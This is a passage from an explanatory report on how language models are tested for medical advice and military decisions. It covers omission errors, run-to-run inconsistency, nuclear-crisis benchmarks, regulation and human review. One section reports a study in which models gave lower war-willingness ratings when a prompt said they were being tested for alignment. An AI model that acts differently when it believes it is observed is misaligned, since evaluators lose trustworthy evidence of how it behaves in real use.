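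More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. To count these in proportion to their seriousness, the researchers used weighted versions of two standard measures. Precision is the share of the model's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the model recommended. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. The overall score, F1, combines the two measures:

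F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a patient needs four actions, with weights of 24, 8, 1 and 1. A model recommends all but the most important one and adds nothing inappropriate. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 10/34, or 29%, and its F1 is 0.45. A doctor reading the answer would see three correct recommendations and no mistakes. Nearly all the systems had lower recall than precision.

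The four clinical retrieval tools had the lowest rates of severe error, with no statistically significant differences between them. As a group, they also scored higher than the best open model and the best general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Asking for a complete answer helped the general models but made the retrieval tools worse, perhaps because the tools' developers had already given them detailed instructions.

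The retrieval tools may not always perform better. A 2026 study by Vishwanath and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that general models outperformed specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks. A hospital choosing between them should probably test both on its own cases.

#### Clinically equivalent variants

For each case, specialists also chose ten changes, such as an extra item of medical history, that altered the patient's description but not the right advice. This produced 1,000 variants. Every model did worse on them, though performance fell less for the retrieval tools than for the general models.

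Some of this decline may be ordinary variation between runs. The paper's chart shows the worst score on a case as the number of variants rises. Like worst-at-k, that score would fall even if the wording never changed, because each additional answer is another chance of a low score. Repeating the original case the same number of times would separate the effect of the wording from the variation between runs.

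The variants also add less evidence than the same number of independent tasks would, because results for different versions of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. By the formula for effective sample size, 1,100 tasks with 11 versions per case are equivalent to only about 116 to 183 independent tasks. A severe-error rate of 2.9% is therefore equivalent to only three to five independent failures, too few to estimate the best system's rate precisely.

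#### Teams of models

The researchers also tested whether models could correct each other. They used three arrangements: a model reviewing its own answer, a chain of models each revising the previous one's answer, and a final model combining the separate answers of a group.

These teams did not always do better than the best single model. The gains depended on a strong model doing the final review, and some combinations made the advice worse. Having a model review an answer from another developer's model worked better than having it review its own, by 2.6 percentage points on average. This fits the earlier evidence that models from different companies share fewer errors, but the small gain suggests that they still share many.

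#### A randomised study of 101 physicians

Wu and colleagues then tested whether AI helped doctors with the same cases. They recruited 101 US physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied between physicians.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Those who used it did better still, but that comparison is weaker evidence because physicians chose whether to use it. More skilled physicians may have used AI more often, or physicians may have used it mainly on certain kinds of cases.

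The gains were modest, and physicians with AI still scored below leading models working alone. In the 222 cases where a physician consulted the supplied model, they sent it only 1.8 messages on average. Many appropriate recommendations appeared in the chat but not in the physician's final plan. The physicians and the model made partly different mistakes, so adding all of the model's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the model's advice alone.

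#### How far to trust the harm rates

The scoring software often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the patient's own doctor. The 24.6% figure is therefore how often harm was possible if a doctor treated the answer as a complete plan. Actual harm would probably be much less common, because doctors add steps of their own.

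The software agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other (kappas of 0.80 and 0.78), so careless grading is unlikely to explain the results. The ranking changed little when the researchers excluded categories such as counselling or penalised long answers. The comparison between systems is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

The cases came from outpatients with puzzling but mostly non-urgent problems, and most of the specialists who rated the actions worked at academic hospitals. The results may not apply to emergency departments, hospital wards or simple complaints. The models also had only one response per case, with no follow-up questions about missing facts, although the researchers added details to make the cases clear.

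### Medication reviews on NHS records

Normand and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model from August 2025, on the records of 277 actual patients in Cheshire and Merseyside. Such records are less tidy than written cases. The model had to review each patient's medication, find problems that needed action and propose what to do. A clinician with expertise in medication safety then checked each review.

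The study deliberately included many patients at high risk, so its rates don't describe the whole population.

| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Had a problem that needed action | 206 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 206 |
| All of the patient's problems correctly identified | 121 |
| Correct action also proposed | 71 |
| Had no such problem | 71 |
| Of these, correctly left alone | 59 |

The model flagged every patient who had a problem, and it was right about whether a patient had one in 95.7% of cases. But its review was fully correct for only 130 patients, or 46.9% (71 with a correct action and 59 correctly left alone). Among patients who had a problem, its review was fully correct for only 34%.

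Exam-style knowledge was not the main weakness. The researchers found 178 failures, and only 25 of them (14%) came from wrong facts.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without enough information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate, an immune-suppressing drug, without consulting a specialist |
| Applying a guideline without considering the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines for a frail 80-year-old woman |
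| Misunderstanding how the NHS works | 30 | Stopping one of two ramipril tablets that together made up the intended dose |
| Getting facts wrong | 25 | Mistaking Monomil XL, a heart drug, for an opioid |
| Choosing the right goal but unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

Looking up drugs in a database could have prevented the mistake about Monomil XL, but not most of the others. Retrieval tools did succeed in NOHARM, possibly because its cases had been edited to include the necessary details, which made knowing the right guideline more useful. The NHS records contained only coded entries, without the doctors' written notes, and the model often needed to recognise that something was missing.

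A clinician judged that, if someone had followed the advice without checking it, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One recommendation, to stop the heart drug verapamil immediately, could have caused severe harm. Mistakes in emergency care might well be more dangerous than those in routine medication reviews.

#### Ten reviews of the same patient

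The researchers also ran the model ten times on each patient and had a second model score each review from 0 to 1. Only 27 of 190 patients (14.2%) received highly consistent reviews, which the study defined as scores with a standard deviation below 0.1. On average, a patient's highest and lowest scores differed by 0.55. The scoring model was much more consistent than the tested model, so it accounts for little of this variation.

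The decision to flag a patient was more stable than the full review, but only for patients with problems. When the first run flagged a patient, another run did too 96.4% of the time. At that rate, a second run would miss about seven of the 206 patients with problems, so the perfect detection rate was partly luck. When the first run found nothing wrong, another run flagged the patient 37.1% of the time, so a practice that reran the model as a precaution would create many false alarms.

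The study had only one clinician, who saw the model's review before judging it and may have been influenced by it. The clinician agreed with the model on 95.7% of patients, but repeated runs of the model would agree with the first on only 87.8%. Normand and colleagues treat this gap of about eight points as the minimum effect of the bias. That is doubtful, because random variation can produce the same gap. On yes-or-no questions, for example, the erratic Model B is right 90% of the time, but two of its runs agree only 82% of the time.

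The test may also understate what current systems can do. The model is more than a year old, had no access to drug references, couldn't ask for more information, and was told to recommend decisive action. But it did well on the usual measure, HealthBench, where OpenAI reported a score of 57.6% for it, close to o3's 59.8%. A good HealthBench score therefore did not guarantee reliable medication reviews.

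More reasoning didn't help either. gpt-oss-120b's average score was 0.459 at medium reasoning effort and 0.435 at high effort, where it raised more false alarms. Google's MedGemma, which has extra medical training, scored 0.239, higher than the general model it came from (0.196) but far lower than gpt-oss-120b.

### OpenAI's figures from everyday use

More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). In June 2026 the company reported that the share of health replies in which automated monitors flagged at least one possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. OpenAI also asked physicians to compare replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, with replies written by other physicians. Across 3,500 reviewed replies, the model's received higher ratings.

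Unlike any benchmark, a monitor of this kind covers the questions people actually ask. It can also reveal a sudden drop in performance after an update, or a new kind of error that no test had included.

However, the monitor measures how many replies it flags, which may differ from how many contain errors. Suppose 5% of replies contain an error and the monitor catches 60% of them, with no false alarms. It then flags 3% of replies. If a new model reduces that rate by 71%, the monitor flags 0.87%. If the monitor still catches 60% of errors, the true error rate has fallen to 1.45%, also a 71% fall. If the new model's errors are harder to spot and the monitor catches only 30%, the true rate is 2.9%, a fall of 42%.

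OpenAI gave the percentage fall but not the rates before and after. If the rate fell from 1% to 0.29%, the monitor would still flag 2.9 million replies in every billion. Physicians would need to check a random sample of unflagged replies to estimate how many errors the monitor misses. A monitor for factual errors may also miss omissions, the main source of severe errors in NOHARM.

OpenAI's tests before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians have a similar limit. Physicians tested 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the replies safe and accurate. If each conversation had one reply, about 28 replies failed. This failure rate is much lower than the severe-error rates in NOHARM, but the cases and the task were different, and a physician can easily miss an omission when reading a single reply.

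A study in *Nature* found safety gaps in 17% of summaries from Google's health agent, although the agent did better than Gemini at personal health tasks (reported by Diaz, 2026, in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*).

These tests measure the quality of written advice, but newer products also take actions. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes agents, added in November 2026, that can operate other healthcare software. A high score for advice does not show that an agent will enter the right order in the right patient's record.

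### What regulators require before clinical use

The US, UK and EU decide whether software is a medical device largely by what its maker says it is for. A general chatbot that its maker does not present as a medical product can usually avoid the rules for medical devices, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

In the United States, software intended for diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device, and riskier devices need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals, but not software that advises patients. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let professionals review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

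The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI in such devices as high-risk and adds requirements for risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

In the United Kingdom, medical software must meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and its maker must register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. NHS safety standards require both the maker and the organisation that uses the software to assess its clinical risks and document them in a safety case.

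None of these laws sets a maximum error rate for language models. The US exemption is also poorly suited to errors of omission, because a doctor cannot review the basis for a recommendation that the software never made.

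## How do armed forces test language models, and what have they found?

Armed forces can grade a model's summaries, supply calculations and answers about regulations, but many military decisions have no agreed right answer. Researchers test models on these decisions by comparing their work with experts' checklists, or by asking the same question repeatedly to see whether the advice changes. In 2026, the best of 20 models got 62% of the items on such a checklist right. In another test, eight models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of questions about nuclear crises. The Pentagon's 2024 manual for operational tests of AI excludes language models, though about 1.7 million Pentagon personnel have since used them.

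### Which military tasks have a right answer?

Much of the work that staff give to GenAI.mil is, in principle, easy to check against a document or a calculation, but a choice between courses of action is not.

| Task | What testers can compare the answer with | What they can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise an intelligence report | The report | Invented and missing facts |
| Work out fuel for a convoy | Distance, vehicles and consumption rates | Accuracy |
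| Answer a question about regulations | The regulation | Accuracy and support for citations |
| Recommend a course of action | The opinions of experienced planners | Completeness, consistency, broken rules |

*SALUTE* (2026) is a benchmark that tests models on military doctrine and news, using tasks with checkable answers. One multiple-choice question is about why a unit can postpone setting up surveyed reference points while GPS is working. A model with extra defence training chose the right reason, while two small general models chose a plausible but overgeneral one. The specialised model also beat two versions of Qwen3-8B on all eight tasks. Extra training therefore seems to help with doctrine, though a model that knows doctrine can still write a poor plan.

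Nobody can mark a plan in the same way, because experienced officers disagree about what to do. A commander carries out only one plan, so nobody learns how the alternatives would have turned out. A bad plan can also succeed by luck. Wars are rare, and their records are often secret. Enemies adapt, so a recommendation that worked in one exercise may fail in the next against an opponent who has studied it.

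### Marking a planning brief against a checklist

One solution is to test models on mission analysis, a step that comes before choosing a plan. A military staff reads its orders and the intelligence, then prepares a brief setting out what it has to achieve, what limits apply, what it doesn't know and what could go wrong. Experts can often agree on what the brief should contain even when they would choose different plans.

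*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests this step. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which has also tested language models with the Pentagon.

1. Experts invented ten crises involving real countries. Each came with 10 to 12 documents, some of which contained unconfirmed reports or figures that did not match.
2. The experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items. Most are things a brief should contain, and about 12% are specific mistakes it should avoid.
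3. Twenty models each wrote at least three briefs per crisis, with a limit of 3,000 words.
4. GPT-5.6 marked every brief against the list, without seeing the documents.

Each requirement is worth 9, 5 or 2 points, depending on its importance, and each mistake deducts 5 or 9 points. The score is the points earned minus the points lost, divided by the total available. Suppose a list has two requirements worth 9 points, two worth 5 and one worth 2, for a total of 30. A brief that misses one 9-point requirement and the 2-point requirement scores 19/30, or 0.63. If it also contains a 9-point mistake, its score falls to 10/30, or 0.33.

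The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right and scored 0.57. Grok 4.6 scored 0.54 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.51. Because the test covers only ten crises, each score has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable. All 20 models did worse when the answer required more judgement.

| Where the answer comes from | Requirements met, all models |
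|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Combined from several documents | 49% |
| Inferred, because no document states it | 33% |

In one test scenario, US forces have to protect civilians in Cuba, and the models had to explain how doing so would weaken the Cuban government's main source of strength. Claude Opus 5 listed the government's weaknesses in one section and called for the release of evidence about killings in another, but never connected the two. The models were also better at describing the current situation than at preparing for later decisions. They met 72% of the requirements about limits on the operation but only 31% of those about what the commander would need to know before making those decisions.

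Omissions were the main problem, as in NOHARM, the test of medical advice. A keyword search of the marker's explanations classed 60% of the unmet requirements as outright omissions and under 2% as wrong or unsupported content, and left 28% unclassified. But the models also made about four of the listed mistakes per brief, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

The word limit caused some of the omissions. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.08 and GPT-5.4's by 0.12. More reasoning effort made little difference. It changed a model's score by at most 0.08, and lowered scores about as often as it raised them.

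Claude Fable 5.1's safety filter cut off nine of its briefs in mid-sentence, including every brief on one of the crises. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues scored these briefs as they were, which seems right, since a staff can't use half a brief during a crisis. The model scored about as well as Claude Opus 5 on its remaining briefs.

To check these marks, four qualified military planners marked a sample of 190 items. They split two against two on 26 items, and their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.42. GPT-5.6 agreed with the planners' majority on 78% of the other 164, about as well as the planners agreed with each other. Agreement was much worse on the gravest mistakes (a kappa of 0.21), partly because graders had to mark a "pass" when a brief contained the mistake. The figure of four mistakes per brief is therefore less certain than the share of requirements met.

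The test also lacks a human comparison. A planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues spent their experts' time on the checklist instead. An ordinary staff might score higher or lower than 62% in the time available.

### Crisis advice that changes between runs

A checklist can show that a brief is incomplete, but not whether the model would recommend the same action if an officer asked again. Crisis simulations can test this. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early simulation in which models chose from 27 fixed actions over 14 simulated days, and every model escalated the conflict at first. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth instead let models answer in their own words, which is closer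 to how military staff would use them.

The simulation was a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Each of five models advised the US president 20 times at a temperature of 1, and the researchers repeated the whole exercise 20 times. They needed a score that would ignore differences in style and pick up differences in advice, and calculated it like this:

1. A small language model converts each word fragment in two answers into a vector that depends on the words around it.
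2. Software matches each fragment with the most similar one in the other answer.
3. It averages the similarities in both directions, combines the two averages, and rescales the result to run from about 0 to 1.
4. It subtracts the result from 1, so identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones score about 1.
5. It averages this inconsistency score over all 190 pairs that 20 answers can form.

To interpret the scores, Shrivastava and colleagues altered texts on other subjects in known ways. The average score was 0.08 when they replaced words with synonyms, 0.17 when they rearranged sentences, and 0.37 when they changed the meaning but kept most of the words. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in meaning.

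All five models scored above that level. In one pair of answers from GPT-4, which scored 0.73, the first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for the time being. The second recommended a hotline between the two governments, $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences, and permission for sailors to use non-lethal force against militia boats. The advice became more consistent once the scenario asked for a response to one specific incident, in which a US ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties, probably because fewer responses were reasonable.

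Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced the inconsistency, but the OpenAI models still scored above 0.25. At temperature zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning made most of them about as inconsistent as a temperature of 0.2 did. Two officers who describe the same crisis in their own words may therefore get different advice even if the software has no randomness.

The score doesn't distinguish contradictory advice from compatible advice. GPT-4's two answers may be parts of one sensible plan, since a president could both withdraw the destroyer and set up a hotline. Conversely, two long answers may score as similar even though only one recommends firing first, a problem that also arises with drug doses. All five models are now out of date, and four came from OpenAI.

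#### Nuclear decisions with fixed options

Having models choose from fixed options avoids the problem of comparing free text. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models this way for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and Scale AI. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences that increased the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times at a temperature of 1, with the options in a new random order each time.

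Half the scenarios concern escalation. The options are not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The last column below gives the share of prompts on which a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | Same answer in all 5 runs | Nuclear in some runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
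| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

The overall figure of 43% may make the models seem less consistent on a typical prompt than they are. If a model gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt, all five runs would agree on about 44% of prompts (0.85^5), and at least four would agree on about 84%. In the test, at least four runs agreed on only 67%, which suggests that the models answer some prompts consistently and others much closer to randomly. Some of the disagreement may also come from the changing order of the options, although the models only slightly favoured particular positions.

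Inconsistency explains many of the most alarming answers. For 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear choices, another run of the same prompt gave a non-nuclear answer. An officer who asked only once could get a recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike largely by chance. But a consistent model isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

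The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because nuclear doctrines differ and some states openly threaten early use. The test has no right answers, so it can't show whether models should answer differently for different countries.

Consistency also varied with the subject. When the question was whether a state should build nuclear weapons, the five runs gave the same answer on 99% of prompts, nearly always against building them. A developer that tested only this kind of question could report near-perfect consistency for a model that answers questions about crises inconsistently.

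Fixed options can also distort the results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, the models proposed cooperating with conditions, which the original prompts had not allowed because the only options were to cooperate or not. Many of the alternatives that models proposed were still close to the answer the same model usually gave.

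For tests without a right answer, Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every prompt, shuffling the options, varying the country, checking for missing options, and counting refusals. Too few repeats can leave a test inconclusive. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) compared the legal and moral risks of three models' decisions in a simulated crisis, but several apparent differences between regions were not statistically significant.

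Like the planning test, the nuclear benchmark has no human baseline. Officers might also change their advice if they faced the same crisis five times, so the results can't show that models are less consistent than people.

### When a prompt mentions that it is a test

Test results are useful only if a model behaves the same way outside the test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as either high or low, which gives 32 combinations. Every model rated each combination ten times, then did so again with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

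That sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. The rating fell for all 20 models, by 5 to 27 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average dropped from 26.8 to almost zero.

The factors behind the ratings changed as well. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. After adjustment for the narrower range of scores, this was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths hardly changed on average. An evaluator who saw only the answers from the announced test could easily conclude that the models' main concern was avoiding civilian deaths.

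Testers rarely state the purpose of a real test so bluntly, so the effect in an ordinary acceptance test is probably smaller. The scenario was also very simple, and a leader's rating of a war in the abstract is very different from a staff officer's question about a convoy. Testers can easily check for the effect by running the same cases with and without signs of a test, and treating a large difference as a warning that the score may not reflect how the model performs in use.

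### Red-teaming models for military medicine

The Pentagon has also asked its own staff to look for failures, a method called red-teaming. In a pilot that officials announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts used fictional patients to test three well-known language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran the exercise for the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*, the participants reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, including some related to patients' demographics.

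We can't calculate a failure rate from the 800 findings without knowing how many prompts the participants sent. If 200 people sent 40 prompts each, the rate would be 10%, but if they sent 400 each, it would be 1%. Neither rate would predict how often the models fail in a clinic, because the participants were trying to make them fail. Several people may also have found the same weakness, and officials described the findings as "potential" vulnerabilities.

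The Pentagon kept the models' names secret, even from the participants, to prevent bias. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether one model was worse than the others or whether later versions fixed the problems.

Red-teaming is better suited to finding kinds of failure than to measuring how often they occur. Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* reported that officials planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future products. That would be a sensible next step. If clinicians found that a model omitted drug allergies from certain notes, testers could collect several thousand such notes, run each candidate model on them, and estimate its omission rate with a known margin of error.

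### What the test rules ask for

The United States has detailed rules for testing military AI, but the main ones were written for AI other than language models. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its intended users in realistic conditions. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck". It explicitly excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until suitable test procedures mature.

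Much of what the manual requires would suit language models anyway. Testers have to use a set of cases that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. It should include both familiar and unfamiliar situations, and allow for faulty inputs. Testers must examine the whole system, including the people who use it, and work out the consequences of its errors. They also have to keep testing after the system enters service. A unit that buys a language model could follow these steps voluntarily.

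The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. It says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable and can change with small changes in the input. Frequent updates make it even harder to generalize from one test to the next. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start, writing testable requirements, and adding mathematical proofs where possible. It leaves problems specific to generative AI to later editions.

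The guidebook also draws on the CDAO's own frameworks, which divide testing into four areas: the model, its integration with other systems, the people who use it, and its performance in operations. A language model can do well in the first area but fail in others, for example if it summarises reports accurately but the software sends it outdated ones.

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), lists reliability as one of five principles for military AI, alongside human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, and the mitigation of bias and harm. It makes named senior officers responsible for applying these principles. Like the American documents, it mainly covers how an organisation should reach a decision, so two teams could both follow it and still accept different error rates.

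#### A common test system

In early 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a common test system called Mystic Depot. The agencies wanted an "evaluation harness", software that runs the same tests on any supplier's model and reports the results in the same form. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’*, the harness had to work on unclassified and classified networks, attack models automatically to find weaknesses, and simulate poor or broken communications. The agencies also asked for government benchmarks that suppliers can't easily game.

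Peck reported in Military Times that the harness is required to compare people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI, to find out whether the combination does better than either. This would fill a gap in the published research, because the planning and nuclear benchmarks make no such comparison and so can't show whether a staff would be better off with the model.

A common harness can give every model the same crisis under the same conditions, but experts still have to decide what a good recommendation contains, and the four planners who marked the briefs often disagreed.

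#### Agents that change after the test

Agents make old test results less informative. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented test practices and found that agents weaken eight assumptions behind them. For instance, most methods assume that the system in use is the one that was tested. An agent that keeps a memory changes with each task, even if nobody updates it. An agent may also choose new sources or tools, or delegate work to agents that were not part of the test.

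Richard and colleagues argue that a good test record can satisfy the rules without justifying confidence in the system in use, because the notes an agent stores after testing can change its behaviour. For example, an agent might pass its tests in January and then spend six months summarising reports from a quiet border. Its notes could then lead it to treat a sudden build-up of troops as another exercise. The January results would still be accurate, but only for the agent as it was before it had those notes.

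They think narrower claims are still possible if test methods improve. Developers could restrict an agent to a defined mission, have software block forbidden actions as the agent works, check its whole sequence of steps, and measure how much its behaviour varies between runs. Test evidence would also expire after a set date, so the tests would need repeating. The Department of War already faces this problem, having launched Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight throughout its development and use.

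### Adoption has moved faster than the rules

Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that a senior official told a conference in September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. By that September, 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 of them seemed to use it nearly every day. Staff had built 100,000 agents on the platform by April. The department also plans to put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks.

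The US military added ChatGPT to the platform in August 2026 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Security tests look for ways to steal data or take control of a system, so a model could pass them all and still leave the enemy's reserves out of a summary.

The department reportedly cut the staff of its operational test office by about half in 2025. That office issued the manual and would have to write the missing procedures for language models, so the cut probably makes a quick update less likely. It doesn't mean that testing has halved, because other parts of the department also test AI.

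Most users do office work, where errors are usually easy to correct, so broad access alone isn't evidence of recklessness. The stakes are higher in military operations. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, used Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Maven, Palantir's military data platform.

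### The dispute over autonomous weapons

The department and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disagree about how ready the models are and who should set limits on their use. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 it said that frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The department refused to accept restrictions from a supplier, and maintains that it should decide how to use a product it has bought, within the law. Its own policy requires human judgement over the use of force.

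The department cites competition with other powers as its reason for speed. Graham reported that its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by calling "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. The argument has some force, because a commander without a useful tool can also make fatal mistakes, but the evidence for it is thin. Usage figures show that staff find the models convenient, but people who don't notice an error will keep using the tool that made it. A comparison of staffs with and without a model, of the kind Mystic Depot called for, would be much better evidence.

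Published tests give Anthropic's claim some indirect support. Models often changed their advice between identical runs, missed most of the judgements that planners had to infer, and gave different answers when a prompt mentioned a test. But these tests used written scenarios, and none had a model control a weapon. A narrow system that recognises one type of missile could be far more reliable than a general model advising on a war. Anthropic knows more than outsiders do about how its models fail, but its claim still needs to be tested on actual weapons, with a stated failure rate and conditions of use.

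The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that it considers a danger to military systems. By September 2026, it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The replacement models will also need to be tested.

Courts have so far reached different conclusions about the designation. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November,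 according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). These cases concern free speech and the security of suppliers, so they are unlikely to settle how reliable a model must be before it controls a weapon.

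## Does a human reviewer catch the errors that remain?

Human reviewers catch some of a model's errors, but they miss many and sometimes reject correct advice. In one trial, doctors who got wrong advice on half their cases scored about 14 percentage points lower than doctors who got correct advice on all of them. Clinics in Kenya had better results when clinicians decided first and a model checked their decisions, interrupting only when it found a serious problem.

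### What a reviewer needs

Most plans for using language models in medicine or defence end with a person approving the output. A person can notice problems that no rule covers, phone the patient, and take responsibility for the decision. The main weakness of this safeguard is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Suppose a doctor approves discharge summaries drafted by a model. A minute is enough to spot a strange dose, but finding a missing penicillin allergy means opening the patient's record. The doctor therefore needs time and information that doesn't come from the model. The doctor must also be skilled enough to write the summary unaided, and that skill may fade after a year of approving drafts. Flagging the doubtful summaries would let the doctor spend ten minutes on a few of them instead of one minute on each, but flags based on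 the model's confidence would miss its confident errors.

### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

If 1 summary in 20 contains a grave error and each review takes five minutes, the doctor will see a grave error every 100 minutes of reviewing, on average. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, that rises to about 83 hours. Nearly all of that time is spent on summaries that were safe, so shortening the reviews seems harmless.

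Like a verifier's alarms, the doctor's suspicions become less reliable as errors become rarer. If 1 in 1,000 summaries has a grave error, and the doctor suspects 80% of those and 5% of the sound ones, fewer than 2% of the suspicions are correct. A doctor who looks into 50 suspicions and finds the model right in 49 of them will probably start to trust the model over their own doubts, and will then catch fewer than 80% of the errors.

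A hospital can measure how many errors a reviewer catches by adding summaries with known errors to the queue and removing them before anyone uses them. Airport security services similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. If the doctor catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, give or take about 11 points. Planting errors also means the reviewer sees them more often, which may help the reviewer stay attentive. As with verifiers, though, the catch rate may be lower for the model's own errors.

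### When patients have to judge the advice themselves

A patient who asks a chatbot for advice at home is usually the only person who checks the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues examined how well people do this in a randomised study of 1,298 UK participants, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants used one of three models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

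| Model | Right course of action, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People who used the models did much worse than the models alone. In every group that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of final answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and was significantly more likely to name a relevant condition.

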